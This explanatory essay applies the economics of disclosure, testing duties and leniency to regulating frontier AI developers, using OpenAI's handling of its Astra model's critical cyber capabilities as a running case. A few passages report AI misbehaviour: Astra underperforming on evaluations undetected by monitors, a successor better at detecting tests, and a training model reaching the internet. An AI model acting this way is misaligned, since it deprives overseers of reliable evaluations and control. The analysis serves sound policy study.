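# Regulating AI developers who privately learn that their models are dangerous

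## What does a developer know that a regulator does not?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of these models have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks without human direction. To prevent such harm, a government has to know which models can do what, and it depends largely on the companies for that information. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe an "information deficit" between industry and government in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*.

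Economists have long studied how to regulate a firm that has private information, meaning information the regulator lacks. Frontier AI complicates this because the developer is still finding out what it has built, and outsiders cannot see how it investigates or what it finds.

### How a developer finds out

A developer's most deliberate source of knowledge is evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, provides for automated tests before deployment, with scores set in advance that point to a dangerous capability. Slower "deep dives", which can include expert attack exercises or laboratory studies, check the results of the automated tests. OpenAI runs the tests on versions of the model that hardly ever refuse a request, to measure the underlying ability. An outsider who buys access tests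 the finished product, and so measures its safeguards as much as its underlying ability. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Employees also use a model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed environments, practical work by staff, and release to the public. A safety review precedes each move to the next stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, attributes some of Astra's release safeguards to what the company learned while its staff were using the model.

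Scaling up can produce capabilities that the developer did not expect. On 22 internal challenges built around software like that in OpenAI's own systems, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into one target and Astra broke into ten. Nobody could have predicted Astra's result from Sol's. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues had warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. Even the developer therefore learns of them only once the model exists, and at that point only the developer and those it invites can run the model.

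A developer also learns about its models from incidents, and it holds the logs. When a model in training reached the live internet through a network fault in September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

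Outsiders get less information than the developer, and they get it later. OpenAI's framework promises public results for "major deployments", but the company may redact or summarise them to protect intellectual property or safety. The promise may never cover a model that is used only inside the company. Public accident records do not fill the gap. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covered only tangible harms from deployed systems and left out near-misses and vulnerabilities.

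The developer is not fully informed either, so some of the danger may be unknown to everyone. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without its monitors noticing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, relays OpenAI's later finding that Astra's successor showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested.

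### The Astra designation

OpenAI's framework grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help;
- it can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets when it has only a high-level goal to work from.

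At that level, OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The commitment is voluntary, since OpenAI (2026) says the framework includes practices beyond what the law currently requires.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It had come to that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI had yet to test Astra with government agencies, and press coverage such as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) relayed the company's account.

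The formal designation came on 1 September, after more testing. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI distrusted the score because in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was supposed to use and attacked through a different published flaw that it recalled from memory. The company then tested Astra on 20 flaws that had become public only after its training data ended, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor. Next, in-house experts, who were allowed to supervise but not help, had it attack a browser and the core of an operating system. Astra broke the browser after 29 hours, but that build lacked some protections of the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official release. It broke the operating system within 12 hours.

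Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the designation, based on a briefing by OpenAI. Rollout began two days later, on 3 September.

The contents of the announcement matter more than the two days. In a single post, OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI itself found the danger, graded it and approved the remedy. Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, its leadership decides, and a committee of its board oversees the decision. This doesn't imply bad faith, since OpenAI spoke before it was certain and slowed its own work. But in August, a regulator without its own access to Astra knew only what OpenAI chose to disclose.

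### Why a developer may continue when society would stop

A regulator could accept knowing less than the developer if the developer wanted what society wants. *Robust Technology Regulation*, by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), gives three reasons why the developer may not.

Suppose a developer is considering one more step of development. If the technology is safe, the developer and society each gain 10. If it is harmful, society loses 100, of which only 20 falls on the developer. If the developer stops, both get zero. A developer that believes the technology is safe with probability *p* expects 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) from continuing, which is positive when *p* exceeds 67 percent. Society's expected payoff, 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), is positive only when *p* exceeds 91 percent. Koh and Sanguanmoo use the term "weak optimism" for a belief between these two thresholds, where the developer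 would continue even though society would want it to stop.

Besides harm to others, the gap can come from outsized private gains. Suppose both sides lose 20 if things go wrong, but society gains only 5 from success while the firm gains 10, perhaps because part of its profit is taken from competitors. Society then needs an 80 percent chance of success to go ahead, while the developer still needs only 67 percent. The remaining source is attitude to risk. Suppose both sides have the developer's original payoffs, a gain of 10 or a loss of 20, but society minds large losses more than in proportion. Under a standard formula for this (utility −e^(−0.1*x*) for a payoff of *x*), society needs a 91 percent chance of success. In that case, the two sides disagree only because they don't know the truth about the technology.

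Limited liability helps explain why the firm may bear so little of the harm. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, and once it is bankrupt, further damage costs its owners nothing. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It might not be able to cover damage on that scale, despite its high valuation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) put that valuation at $1.25 trillion in the latest funding round, but the figure is a price on future profits, and such a disaster would presumably destroy many of them.

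Competition further lowers the developer's bar for continuing. If stopping hands a rival customers worth 4, the developer in the first example continues at any belief above 53 percent. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing intensely for business customers, and safeguards add to a developer's expenses. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones, but only if overall risk does not meaningfully rise and OpenAI publicly announces the change and stays more protective than the rival.

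A developer might also stop too early if most of the benefit goes to users, for example because defenders use its model to repair their software. Koh and Sanguanmoo rule this out by assuming that, for any given belief about the danger, the developer wants at least as much development as society does. OpenAI did slow down in August, including a two-week pause in part of its training, but outsiders cannot tell from the announcements whether it slowed as much as society would have wanted.

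### Hidden knowledge, hidden effort and honest disagreement

A developer can know more than a regulator in several ways, which need different remedies. In the simplest case, hidden knowledge, the developer has a result that the regulator doesn't, such as OpenAI's findings on the night of 6 August. The developer can remedy this by reporting the result truthfully.

Hidden effort is how hard the developer looked for dangerous capabilities and how carefully it guards what it has. A low score on a dangerous-capability test can come from a harmless model or a half-hearted test. OpenAI's advisory group has discretion over when to order a deep dive, so the company decides how thorough the search is. Precautions can also be weak without the regulator seeing it. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs and other model activity that involved tools.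 A developer can report every result truthfully without revealing how much effort it put into testing or precautions.

People can also disagree honestly, judging the risk differently from similar evidence. The security firm Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for the previous model, but none in the hardest group. The system card adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, however, had seen Astra defeat a hardened operating system. The developer was the more alarmed party here, though the Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and a careful reader could conclude that Astra fell short of it. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk in general also vary widely. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and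 75th percentiles differ by a factor of about 100, a gap that more reporting will not close.

### The regulator's problem as an economic model

Koh and Sanguanmoo's economic model has a regulator, a developer and a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. Both players start with the same prior, the probability they assign to the technology being safe before any development, so the model leaves out honest disagreement. As the developer scales the technology up, its belief changes in ways the regulator can't see. This learning process can take any form so long as beliefs don't drift predictably. For example, if a developer at 80 percent runs a test that will leave it at either 95 or 20 percent, the chance of 95 must be four in five, so that the average stays at 80. Development is irreversible, because nobody can unlearn how to build a bomb, so the developer's only decision along the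 way is when to stop.

The regulator moves first, setting a charge for each level at which the developer might stop. The charge can be a tax, a subsidy or, if it is infinite, a prohibition. The charges must satisfy a participation constraint, meaning that the developer must expect to do at least as well under them as by staying out. In the first example above, a developer at 80 percent with nothing more to learn expects 8 − 4 = 4, so an entry fee above 4 would keep it out.

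A regulator could also ask the developer what it believes. A rule that relies on the answer is incentive-compatible if telling the truth is the developer's best choice. The rule "report your belief, and stop if it is below 91 percent" is not incentive-compatible, because the developer whose belief is 80 percent would lose its expected gain of 4 by reporting honestly and can keep that gain by claiming 95 percent.

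It is worse for a regulator not to know what a developer could find, or how fast, than not to know what the developer has already found. Suppose the payoffs are the same, the prior is 80 percent, and the regulator leaves the decision to the developer.

| What the developer can learn before deciding | Its belief afterwards | What it does | Society's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sharp test | 95% (four times in five) or 20% | Continues at 95%, stops at 20% | +3.6 |
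| A blunt test | 85% (four times in five) or 60% | Continues at 85%, stops at 60% | −5.2 |
| Nothing | 80% | Continues | −12 |

A regulator that knows the developer has the sharp test can leave it alone without seeing the result, because the developer will continue or stop exactly when society would. A regulator that doesn't know which row applies can't count on this, but it can judge each rule by its worst-case guarantee, the lowest expected payoff to society across all the cases considered. Leaving the developer free guarantees −12 here, and a ban guarantees 0. The guarantee is an average, so it doesn't rule out harm. Even after good news from the sharp test, a 5 percent chance of disaster remains.

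This pessimistic way of choosing can lead to worse results on average. If the only possibilities were the sharp test and no learning at all, a regulator at least 77 percent sure of the sharp test would do better on average by leaving the developer free. That comparison requires the regulator to put a probability on the developer's learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo think it often cannot, because nobody knows in advance what industry will learn, how quickly, or whether learning is possible at all. The Astra record gives some support for this view. For that model, OpenAI retired the cyber tests it had used to assess the High level, because models had become too capable for them, and brought in others, including two of its own. A regulator that had carefully studied how OpenAI learned about earlier models would have been relying on outdated information.

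A regulator can require reports, check them, and limit what developers do. Anderljung and colleagues proposed much the same in 2023, calling for reporting requirements, safety standards and enforcement powers because self-regulation was unlikely to protect the public sufficiently. Reports reveal what the developer has found if it has a reason to be truthful. Checks, such as outside testing and inspection, catch false reports and some lack of effort. A limit can work even when the regulator knows neither what the developer has found nor how it learns about the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a hard cap on development, paired with a fixed fee, gives the best worst-case guarantee, but the cap also stops developers whose technology is safe.

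## Will developers disclose danger voluntarily, and can a duty to disclose make them test less?

A developer whose model has passed a safety test has good reason to publish the result, because a regulator may wonder why if it publishes nothing. Economists have built a theory of voluntary disclosure on this observation. In the theory's simplest version, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

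### How silence can give a developer away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as it likes but may not lie. If it says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If it says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Paul Milgrom made a similar argument in the same year, and economists call this argument unravelling.

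The same reasoning applies to an evaluation. Suppose a test rates a new model's danger from 1 (mild) to 4 (severe), with each score equally likely. The regulator demands safeguards in proportion to the danger it expects, and these safeguards cost the developer $10 million per point. The regulator knows that the developer has a score, and the regulator can check any score the developer discloses.

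1. If developers kept quiet whatever their score, the regulator would expect the average, 2.5, and silence would cost $25 million. A developer with a 1 would pay only $10 million by showing its score, and a developer with a 2 would pay $20 million, so both show it.
2. The regulator can now infer that a silent developer has a 3 or a 4. It expects 3.5, so silence costs $35 million. A developer with a 3 would pay $30 million by showing its score, so it does.
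3. Only a developer with a 4 has no reason to speak, and its silence gives it away. It pays $40 million either way.

This does not depend on competition. Grossman modeled a monopolist because buyers know least about new products, which often have only one seller. He also distinguished laws that require disclosure from laws that forbid lying. In his setting, a ban on lying is enough to make the seller disclose everything.

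### Where the argument breaks down

The regulator in this example knows that the developer has a score. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a seller with bad news can stay silent if buyers think it may have no news at all. Suppose four developers have no score, four others have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the regulator can't tell who has tested. The developers with a 1 and a 2 publish, and the other six stay silent. The untested models have an expected score of 2.5 each, so the average for the silent group is 17/6, or about 2.8, and silence costs about $28 million. The developer with a 4 saves about $12 million by hiding its score and the developer with a 3 saves about $2 million. Each untested developer pays about $3 million too much because the regulator suspects it of hiding a bad score.

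*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) describes the same problem for investors, who cannot tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or knows something bad. Disclosure is then only partial, and its extent depends on what the audience knows about the testing. In the example, the developer with a 3 starts to publish once the regulator is more than two-thirds sure that any given developer has a score. The developer with a 4 gains from hiding its score as long as any doubt remains. Even if nine in ten developers have a score, hiding reduces what it pays from $40 million to about $35 million.

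An untested developer would like to prove that it has nothing to hide. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that a private auditor could not certify this, because the auditor cannot discover everything a firm knows. They point out that a state has stronger tools, such as subpoenas and testimony under oath. However, Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, finds that a seller discloses less often when either the damages for withholding or the chance of getting caught rises.

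Unravelling also requires evidence that the audience can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's statement that its safeguards are sufficient is closer to the doctor's claim, but test results are more like the diamond's weight if someone independent can repeat or vouch for them.

Unverifiable statements can still carry some information if the two sides want similar things. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much in 1982. Suppose the safe extent of development is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100, and only the developer knows it. The regulator wants to permit exactly that amount. The developer always wants 10 more, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. The developer can credibly say only "low" for values below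 30 and "high" for values above, because if the regulator believed a precise number, the developer would add 10 to it. The regulator responds by permitting 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A developer whose true value is 20 wants 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "low". If the developer wanted 25 more instead of 10, the regulator would learn nothing from what it said.

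Grossman argues that when buyers can't check quality, sellers can instead offer a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. If a seller offers less than full cover, buyers suspect it of misleading them. A frontier developer could in principle guarantee society against disasters, but limited liability caps what the guarantee is worth.

The argument also depends on the audience being able to interpret silence. If the regulator in the first example treated silence as average, the developers with a 3 and a 4 would both stay quiet. Grossman's buyers know that the box could hold 100 apples, but a regulator that has never heard of a dangerous capability will not notice that a developer has failed to mention it. Regulators can be far behind. Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models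 on which other products are built.

Developers may also have legitimate reasons to stay silent. Details of a successful cyberattack could help attackers, and training details could help competitors. If publishing a score costs a developer $12 million in lost secrets, a developer with a score of 3 loses $42 million by publishing and at most $40 million by staying silent, so it stays silent even if the regulator assumes the worst. Showing the result to the regulator in confidence would avoid much of the $12 million cost.

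Voluntary disclosure also requires an audience that cares about the danger. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers suffer the harm themselves, so they pay less for a product that seems risky. But the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought the AI system, and the customers who did may value its hacking skills for testing their own defences. Those customers have little reason to penalise a developer for staying silent. The pressure to disclose would then have to come from the regulator, which needs the legal power to act on a suspicion.

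### Choosing not to know

So far, we have taken as given whether the developer has a test result. But developers decide for themselves whether to test, and a disclosure rule can change that decision.

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that a seller will avoid testing and disclosing only if disclosure is mandatory, which they call a paradox. Suppose everyone knows that a test costs little. If disclosure is voluntary, a silent seller looks as if it has tested and is hiding the result, so it may as well test and publish. Under an effective duty to disclose, silence means that the seller has not tested. Buyers then treat its product as average, so the seller can remain ignorant.

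Polinsky and Shavell extend this to costly tests. In their model, a firm can pay a cost *k* to learn *h*, the average harm its product will cause. Its profit π(*h*) falls as known harm rises. If the firm must disclose what it learns, the information is worth E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]), its average profit when everyone knows the harm minus its profit when everyone assumes average harm. This is positive because the firm can adjust its price to what it learns. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes only when that is more profitable than staying silent. The information is then worth E[max(π(*h*), π*ₛ*)] − π*ₛ*, where π*ₛ* is the profit of a silent firm.

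Testing is always worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary, for two reasons. The firm can hide bad results, which makes testing less risky. And if it doesn't test, it earns less than it would under a duty to disclose, because buyers suspect it of hiding something. Firms therefore test more when disclosure is voluntary.

### A developer deciding whether to run an evaluation

As in the earlier example, the developer and society each gain 10 if the technology is safe, and society loses 100 if it is harmful, including 20 lost by the developer. This time the prior probability that the technology is safe is 92 percent, just above the 91 percent at which society breaks even on a release. Without a test, the developer releases the model, with an expected payoff of 7.6 for itself and 1.2 for society.

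An evaluation costing 1 would raise the belief to 98 percent two times in three and lower it to 80 percent otherwise. At 80 percent, the developer would still release, but society would lose 12 on average. Publishing a good result attracts cautious customers, which is worth an extra 3 to both the developer and society. The regulator may stop a release only if it has evidence.

| Rule | Does the developer test? | What follows a bad result | Developer expects | Society expects |
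|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Yes | The developer hides it and releases | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Duty to disclose | No | There is no result | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Duty to test and disclose | Yes | The regulator stops the release | 7.3 | 6.2 |

Under voluntary disclosure, the test costs the developer 1 and gives it a two-in-three chance of gaining an extra 3, for an expected gain of 2. Under a duty to disclose, the test also carries a one-in-three chance of losing a release worth 4 to the developer. The most the developer would pay for the test therefore drops from 2 to 0.67, which is less than the test costs. If the regulator saw the result, society would gain 6 from the test, before subtracting its cost.

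The duty to disclose can still benefit society in this example. If the test costs less than 0.67, the developer runs it under either rule, and the duty makes society better off by 4 because the regulator stops the bad releases. If the test costs between 0.67 and 2, the duty discourages it, and society loses at most 1.33. If it costs more than 2, the developer doesn't test under either rule. If the discouraged tests cost 1 each, voluntary disclosure would be better for society only if there were more than four of them for every test costing less than 0.67. The case for voluntary disclosure would be stronger if developers quietly fixed the dangers they found, because a discouraged test would then also mean a missed repair.

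The duty discourages this test because the bad result falls in the range of weak optimism. If the bad result were a belief of 50 percent, the developer would stop voluntarily and lose nothing by reporting why, though in practice it might still worry about lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues recognise that developers are reluctant to disclose information that increases their legal exposure, and suggest protecting them from liability arising from reporting.

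Suppose the regulator could act on silence alone, and half of all developers can afford the test. The silent developers are those that never tested, with a belief of 92 percent, and those hiding a result of 80 percent. Their average is 89 percent, which is too low for society, so the regulator would stop them all. Developers that can afford the test would therefore run it and publish good results without any duty to do so. But the regulator would also stop those that cannot afford it, even though, given what anyone knows about their models, society would be better off letting them go ahead.

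### Is less testing always a loss?

Some of the testing that a duty to disclose discourages may not be worth doing. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that voluntary disclosure leads people to gather too much information and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. By contrast, he finds that buyers may need the freedom to keep silent, since otherwise they may not look for socially useful information.

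A summary by Harvard Law School explains the result for sellers with the example of a landowner who can hire a surveyor. If the owner may hide bad findings, a survey can raise the land's price but never lower it, so the owner pays for surveys that cost more than they are worth. If the owner must disclose everything, they hire the surveyor only when they expect the information to add more to the land's value than the survey costs.

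Polinsky and Shavell are less confident in a seller's incentives, because the seller usually captures only part of what information is worth to buyers. When demand is linear, a firm with a duty to disclose gains exactly half of the social value of its information, so it tests too little. They conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, and they found no simple condition that determines which.

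Shavell's result holds when the seller and the buyer know equally little before the investigation. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2020) shows that when sellers already know more about their assets than buyers do, a duty to disclose no longer produces the ideal amount of investigation, and voluntary disclosure can sometimes do better. This seems the more realistic case for frontier AI, since a developer has watched its model throughout training and may suspect what a formal test would show. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous has the most to lose from a test whose result it must report. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms have such suspicions, buyers will take a decision not to test as a bad sign, which partly offsets the incentive to avoid testing.

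The case for less testing looks weak when the dangers are severe. Shavell distinguishes information that can raise value from information that only lets someone learn a fact early. Results from dangerous-capability tests can raise value, because a developer or regulator can use them to stop a release or add safeguards. The developer's private gain from testing is also a poor guide to what testing is worth, because a dangerous model can harm outsiders.

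### When does a duty to test solve the problem?

*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a firm that can invest in finding information about its product and pays a fine if the regulator catches it concealing what it found. In the model, stricter enforcement makes selective reporting less attractive, but it also makes the firm invest less in finding such information.

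A duty to test directly addresses how much developers look for danger. Polinsky and Shavell observe that if a government could perfectly control how much information firms gather, it should also make them disclose it, because the duty to disclose could no longer discourage testing. The last row of the table illustrates this. The developer expects 7.3, less than under the other rules but far more than it would get by giving up on the release, so it has no reason to leave the market.

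It is difficult for regulators to control perfectly what firms test. According to Polinsky and Shavell, US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and did not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers had to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but did not have to test it for longer or check whether the smoke was toxic. Regulators write narrow tests like these because they know less than the firms do.

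AI evaluations leave even more room for a weak test. The result depends on elicitation, meaning the effort that testers put into bringing out what a model can do, including the tools, time and expert help they give it. A required test that stopped after 24 hours would have missed Astra's successful attack on a browser, which took 29. (Its faster attack on an operating system would still have raised the alarm.)

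Suppose the developer in the example can satisfy a duty to test with an evaluation that costs as much as the proper test but misses half of the bad results. Five in six models now pass instead of two in three, and one in five of those that pass would have failed the proper test. If cautious customers still accept the pass, the developer's expected payoff rises from 7.3 to 8.4, while society's falls from 6.2 to 4.7. This poor test is still much better than none. But a test that no model can fail would cost 1 and provide no information, leaving society with 0.2, which is worse than having no duty to test.

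Letting developers choose their own tests can therefore leave buyers less informed. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study sellers who don't know the quality of what they are selling and can choose a test to find out. They conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market. A planner could get more information to buyers and reduce wasteful spending on tests by raising the standard for a pass.

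A duty to test works only if the regulator can tell whether the developer ran the test before the decision it was meant to inform, and how hard the developer tried to find the danger. Logs that record the attempts, the time allowed and the model version would help, as would outside testers who can repeat part of the work. The duty is most useful for dangers that the regulator already knows how to test for. The regulator cannot require a test for a capability that nobody has thought of, so it still depends on the developer's curiosity to discover such capabilities.

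### How completely do developers test and publish?

According to Kolt and colleagues, a full report on a frontier model would include the results of evaluations before and after release, with the underlying code and data, and records of all safety incidents, including near-misses. It would also describe the safeguards and identify internal procedures that had failed or that the developer had not adopted. Other developers and independent experts would see this material. More commercially sensitive details, such as a model's architecture and the computing power behind it, would go only to governments. Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the makers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini already reported some of this information.

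It follows from Dye's argument that checking a published safety report against such a list can't show why a result is missing. If the report contains no results on biological weapons, the developer may never have run the test, or may have run it and left out the result. Counting the gaps in many reports would show how much is missing, but not how often developers had run the test and withheld the result.

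OpenAI's handling of Astra in August and September 2026 is a more detailed example, although it covers one model and mostly one danger, and is known largely from the company's own account. OpenAI's elicitation went well beyond a minimal test. For example, the company checked Astra's perfect ExploitBench score against newer flaws.

OpenAI also published bad news about an unreleased model, which Polinsky and Shavell's theory would not predict. One possible explanation is that the finding might have come out anyway, because OpenAI had publicly committed to act on a Critical finding and government agencies were due to test the model. Another is that strong cyber capabilities attract customers who want to defend their own systems, which makes the news less bad for the company than news of a faulty brake is for a bicycle maker. The record does not show which of these factors mattered most.

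The same record has gaps that an outsider could not have found alone. Astra can underperform without being noticed, so a low score is weak evidence of safety, and OpenAI's promise to publish results may not cover models that only its staff use. Readers also cannot tell from the Astra disclosures how thoroughly OpenAI tested for dangers it did not announce, or how thoroughly its competitors test.

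A regulator could narrow some of these gaps by making developers register each evaluation before they run it. In the example with eight developers, the regulator would know which four had tested, so the developers with a 3 and a 4 could no longer pass for ones that had not. But registration alone would bring back the problem that Matthews and Postlewaite identified, because a developer that feared the result could avoid registering the test. Registration would work better for evaluations that the developer has to run anyway.

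## How can reporting be made the developer's best choice?

With a register of evaluations, a regulator would know that a result exists but would still need the developer to hand it over. Suppose an honest report leads to a delay or restriction that costs the developer *G*. If the developer conceals the result, the regulator finds out with probability *p* and fines it *F*. Concealment then costs *pF* on average, so the developer reports only if *pF* is at least *G*.

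For example, if the delay costs $500 million and the regulator catches one concealment in five, the fine has to be at least $2.5 billion. If the regulator also imposes the delay on every developer it catches, the minimum fine falls to $2 billion, because a caught developer then loses $500 million on top of the fine.

### What a report leads to

The required fine depends heavily on what happens after a developer reports. In the table, the regulator still catches one concealment in five, and *F* is everything a caught developer pays. The last column shows how often the regulator would have to catch concealment if the law capped *F* at $1 billion.

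| What a report leads to | Cost of reporting | Fine needed | Detection rate needed under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delay | $500 million | $2.5 billion | 50% |
| A delay, plus a $300 million penalty for a breach that the report reveals | $800 million | $4 billion | 80% |
| A delay, with that penalty waived because the developer reported | $500 million | $2.5 billion | 50% |
| An automatic halt | $3 billion | $15 billion | No rate is enough |

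Even without a legal cap, a fine can't take more than the firm owns. If the largest possible fine were $10 million and reporting would cause a delay costing $500 million, the firm would lose less by hiding the result, even if it were certain to be caught. The regulator would then have to threaten something other than a fine, such as a ban on selling the model or the prosecution of executives who hid the result.

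Nobody can lobby against an automatic halt once the report is in, but it discourages reporting by the developers whose reports matter most. A developer so alarmed that it would stop anyway loses nothing by reporting, while a weakly optimistic developer, which would continue although society would want it to stop, loses whatever it expected to gain from continuing. The regulator could instead promise a review that ends in a halt one time in six, which lowers the average cost of reporting from $3 billion to $500 million. But a developer with a very alarming result would expect a higher chance of a halt, so it might still stay silent.

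The necessary fine also depends on when the regulator finds out. If concealment comes to light only because the model has caused a disaster, damage claims may already have bankrupted the developer, in which case a fine adds nothing. Suppose half of the one-in-five chance of detection comes from disasters like this. The developer then has only a one-in-ten chance of being caught while it can still pay, so the fine has to be $5 billion instead of $2.5 billion.

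### Leniency for developers that come forward

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models how lenient a regulator should be toward rule-breakers who confess. Those who confess pay a reduced penalty. If rule-breakers stay silent, the regulator may inspect them and impose the full penalty. They confess if the reduced penalty is no higher than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of inspection. The regulator does best by setting these two amounts equal and making the full penalty as high as possible.

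Suppose the full penalty for skipping a required safeguard is $1 billion and the chance of inspection is one in five, so a developer that hides the violation expects to pay $200 million on average. If developers that confess also pay $200 million, they have no reason to hide the violation, and skipping the safeguard is no more attractive than before. The regulator also saves money because it need not inspect those that confess. If 30 of 100 firms have broken the rule and all 30 confess, the regulator carries out 14 inspections instead of 20. With only a handful of frontier developers, this saving hardly matters, and the main benefit would be hearing about the problem earlier.

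A complete amnesty would weaken deterrence. A developer that saves $100 million by skipping a safeguard could confess and keep the money. But a developer that has only discovered a dangerous capability may not have broken any rule, and a penalty for the discovery would discourage testing. In that case, regulators should penalize hiding the result. Kaplow and Shavell give an example from US environmental law, under which failing to report a release of hazardous substances can lead to fines or imprisonment, separate from any penalty for the release itself.

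Leniency alone can't always make reporting a frontier AI developer's best choice. Kaplow and Shavell's regulator can lower the penalty for confessing as far as it likes, but an AI regulator may want the report so that it can delay or restrict the model, and it can't waive that burden without defeating the report's purpose. Suppose a delay would cost the developer $500 million, the fine for concealment is capped at $1 billion, and the chance of detection is one in five. The expected fine is $200 million, which is $300 million less than the cost of the delay, even if the regulator forgives every past breach. The regulator could pay developers the difference, but it would then be rewarding them for building dangerous models.

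Most of the evidence on leniency comes from cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. *The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation* (Chen and Harrington, 2007) describes the US programme after its 1993 revision. A firm that confesses can avoid government fines, and its staff can avoid fines and prison, even if an investigation has already begun. Only one firm in each cartel qualifies, so each member has a reason to confess first.

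In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) applied a model of cartel behaviour to all the indictments and information reports that US authorities issued over 20 years. His statistical tests were consistent with leniency improving both deterrence and detection. This evidence is indirect because nobody can count hidden cartels, and nobody could count hidden test results either. Brenner (2009) found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme had made collusion harder, although his data did not capture the effects of an important revision in 2002.

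More recent figures are also hard to interpret. The OECD's *The future of leniency programmes* (2023) reports that leniency applications in OECD jurisdictions fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2021. *Leniency is back* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, describes a recent uptick. The fall could mean that there were fewer cartels or that fewer of them confessed. An authority that relies on confessions may also investigate less, which lowers *p* and weakens the reason to confess.

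Cartel leniency works partly because several firms share the secret. In a laboratory experiment by Bigoni, Fridolfsson, Le Coq and Spagnolo, high fines combined with immunity for the first firm to report strongly deterred collusion even when the chance of outside detection was zero, apparently because participants feared that their partners would report them. A developer that hides a test result has no such partner. If nobody else can reveal the result, the expected fine is zero, however large the legal penalty.

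### Employees who share the secret

Some of the developer's employees will know about the result, and they can report it as a cartel partner could. Suppose five employees know and each has an independent 10 percent chance of telling the regulator. The chance that at least one does is 41 percent. Combined with the regulator's own one-in-five chance of finding out, this raises *p* to 53 percent and cuts the required fine from $2.5 billion to about $950 million. In practice, employees' choices are not independent, because colleagues hear the same reassurances and may own shares in the same company.

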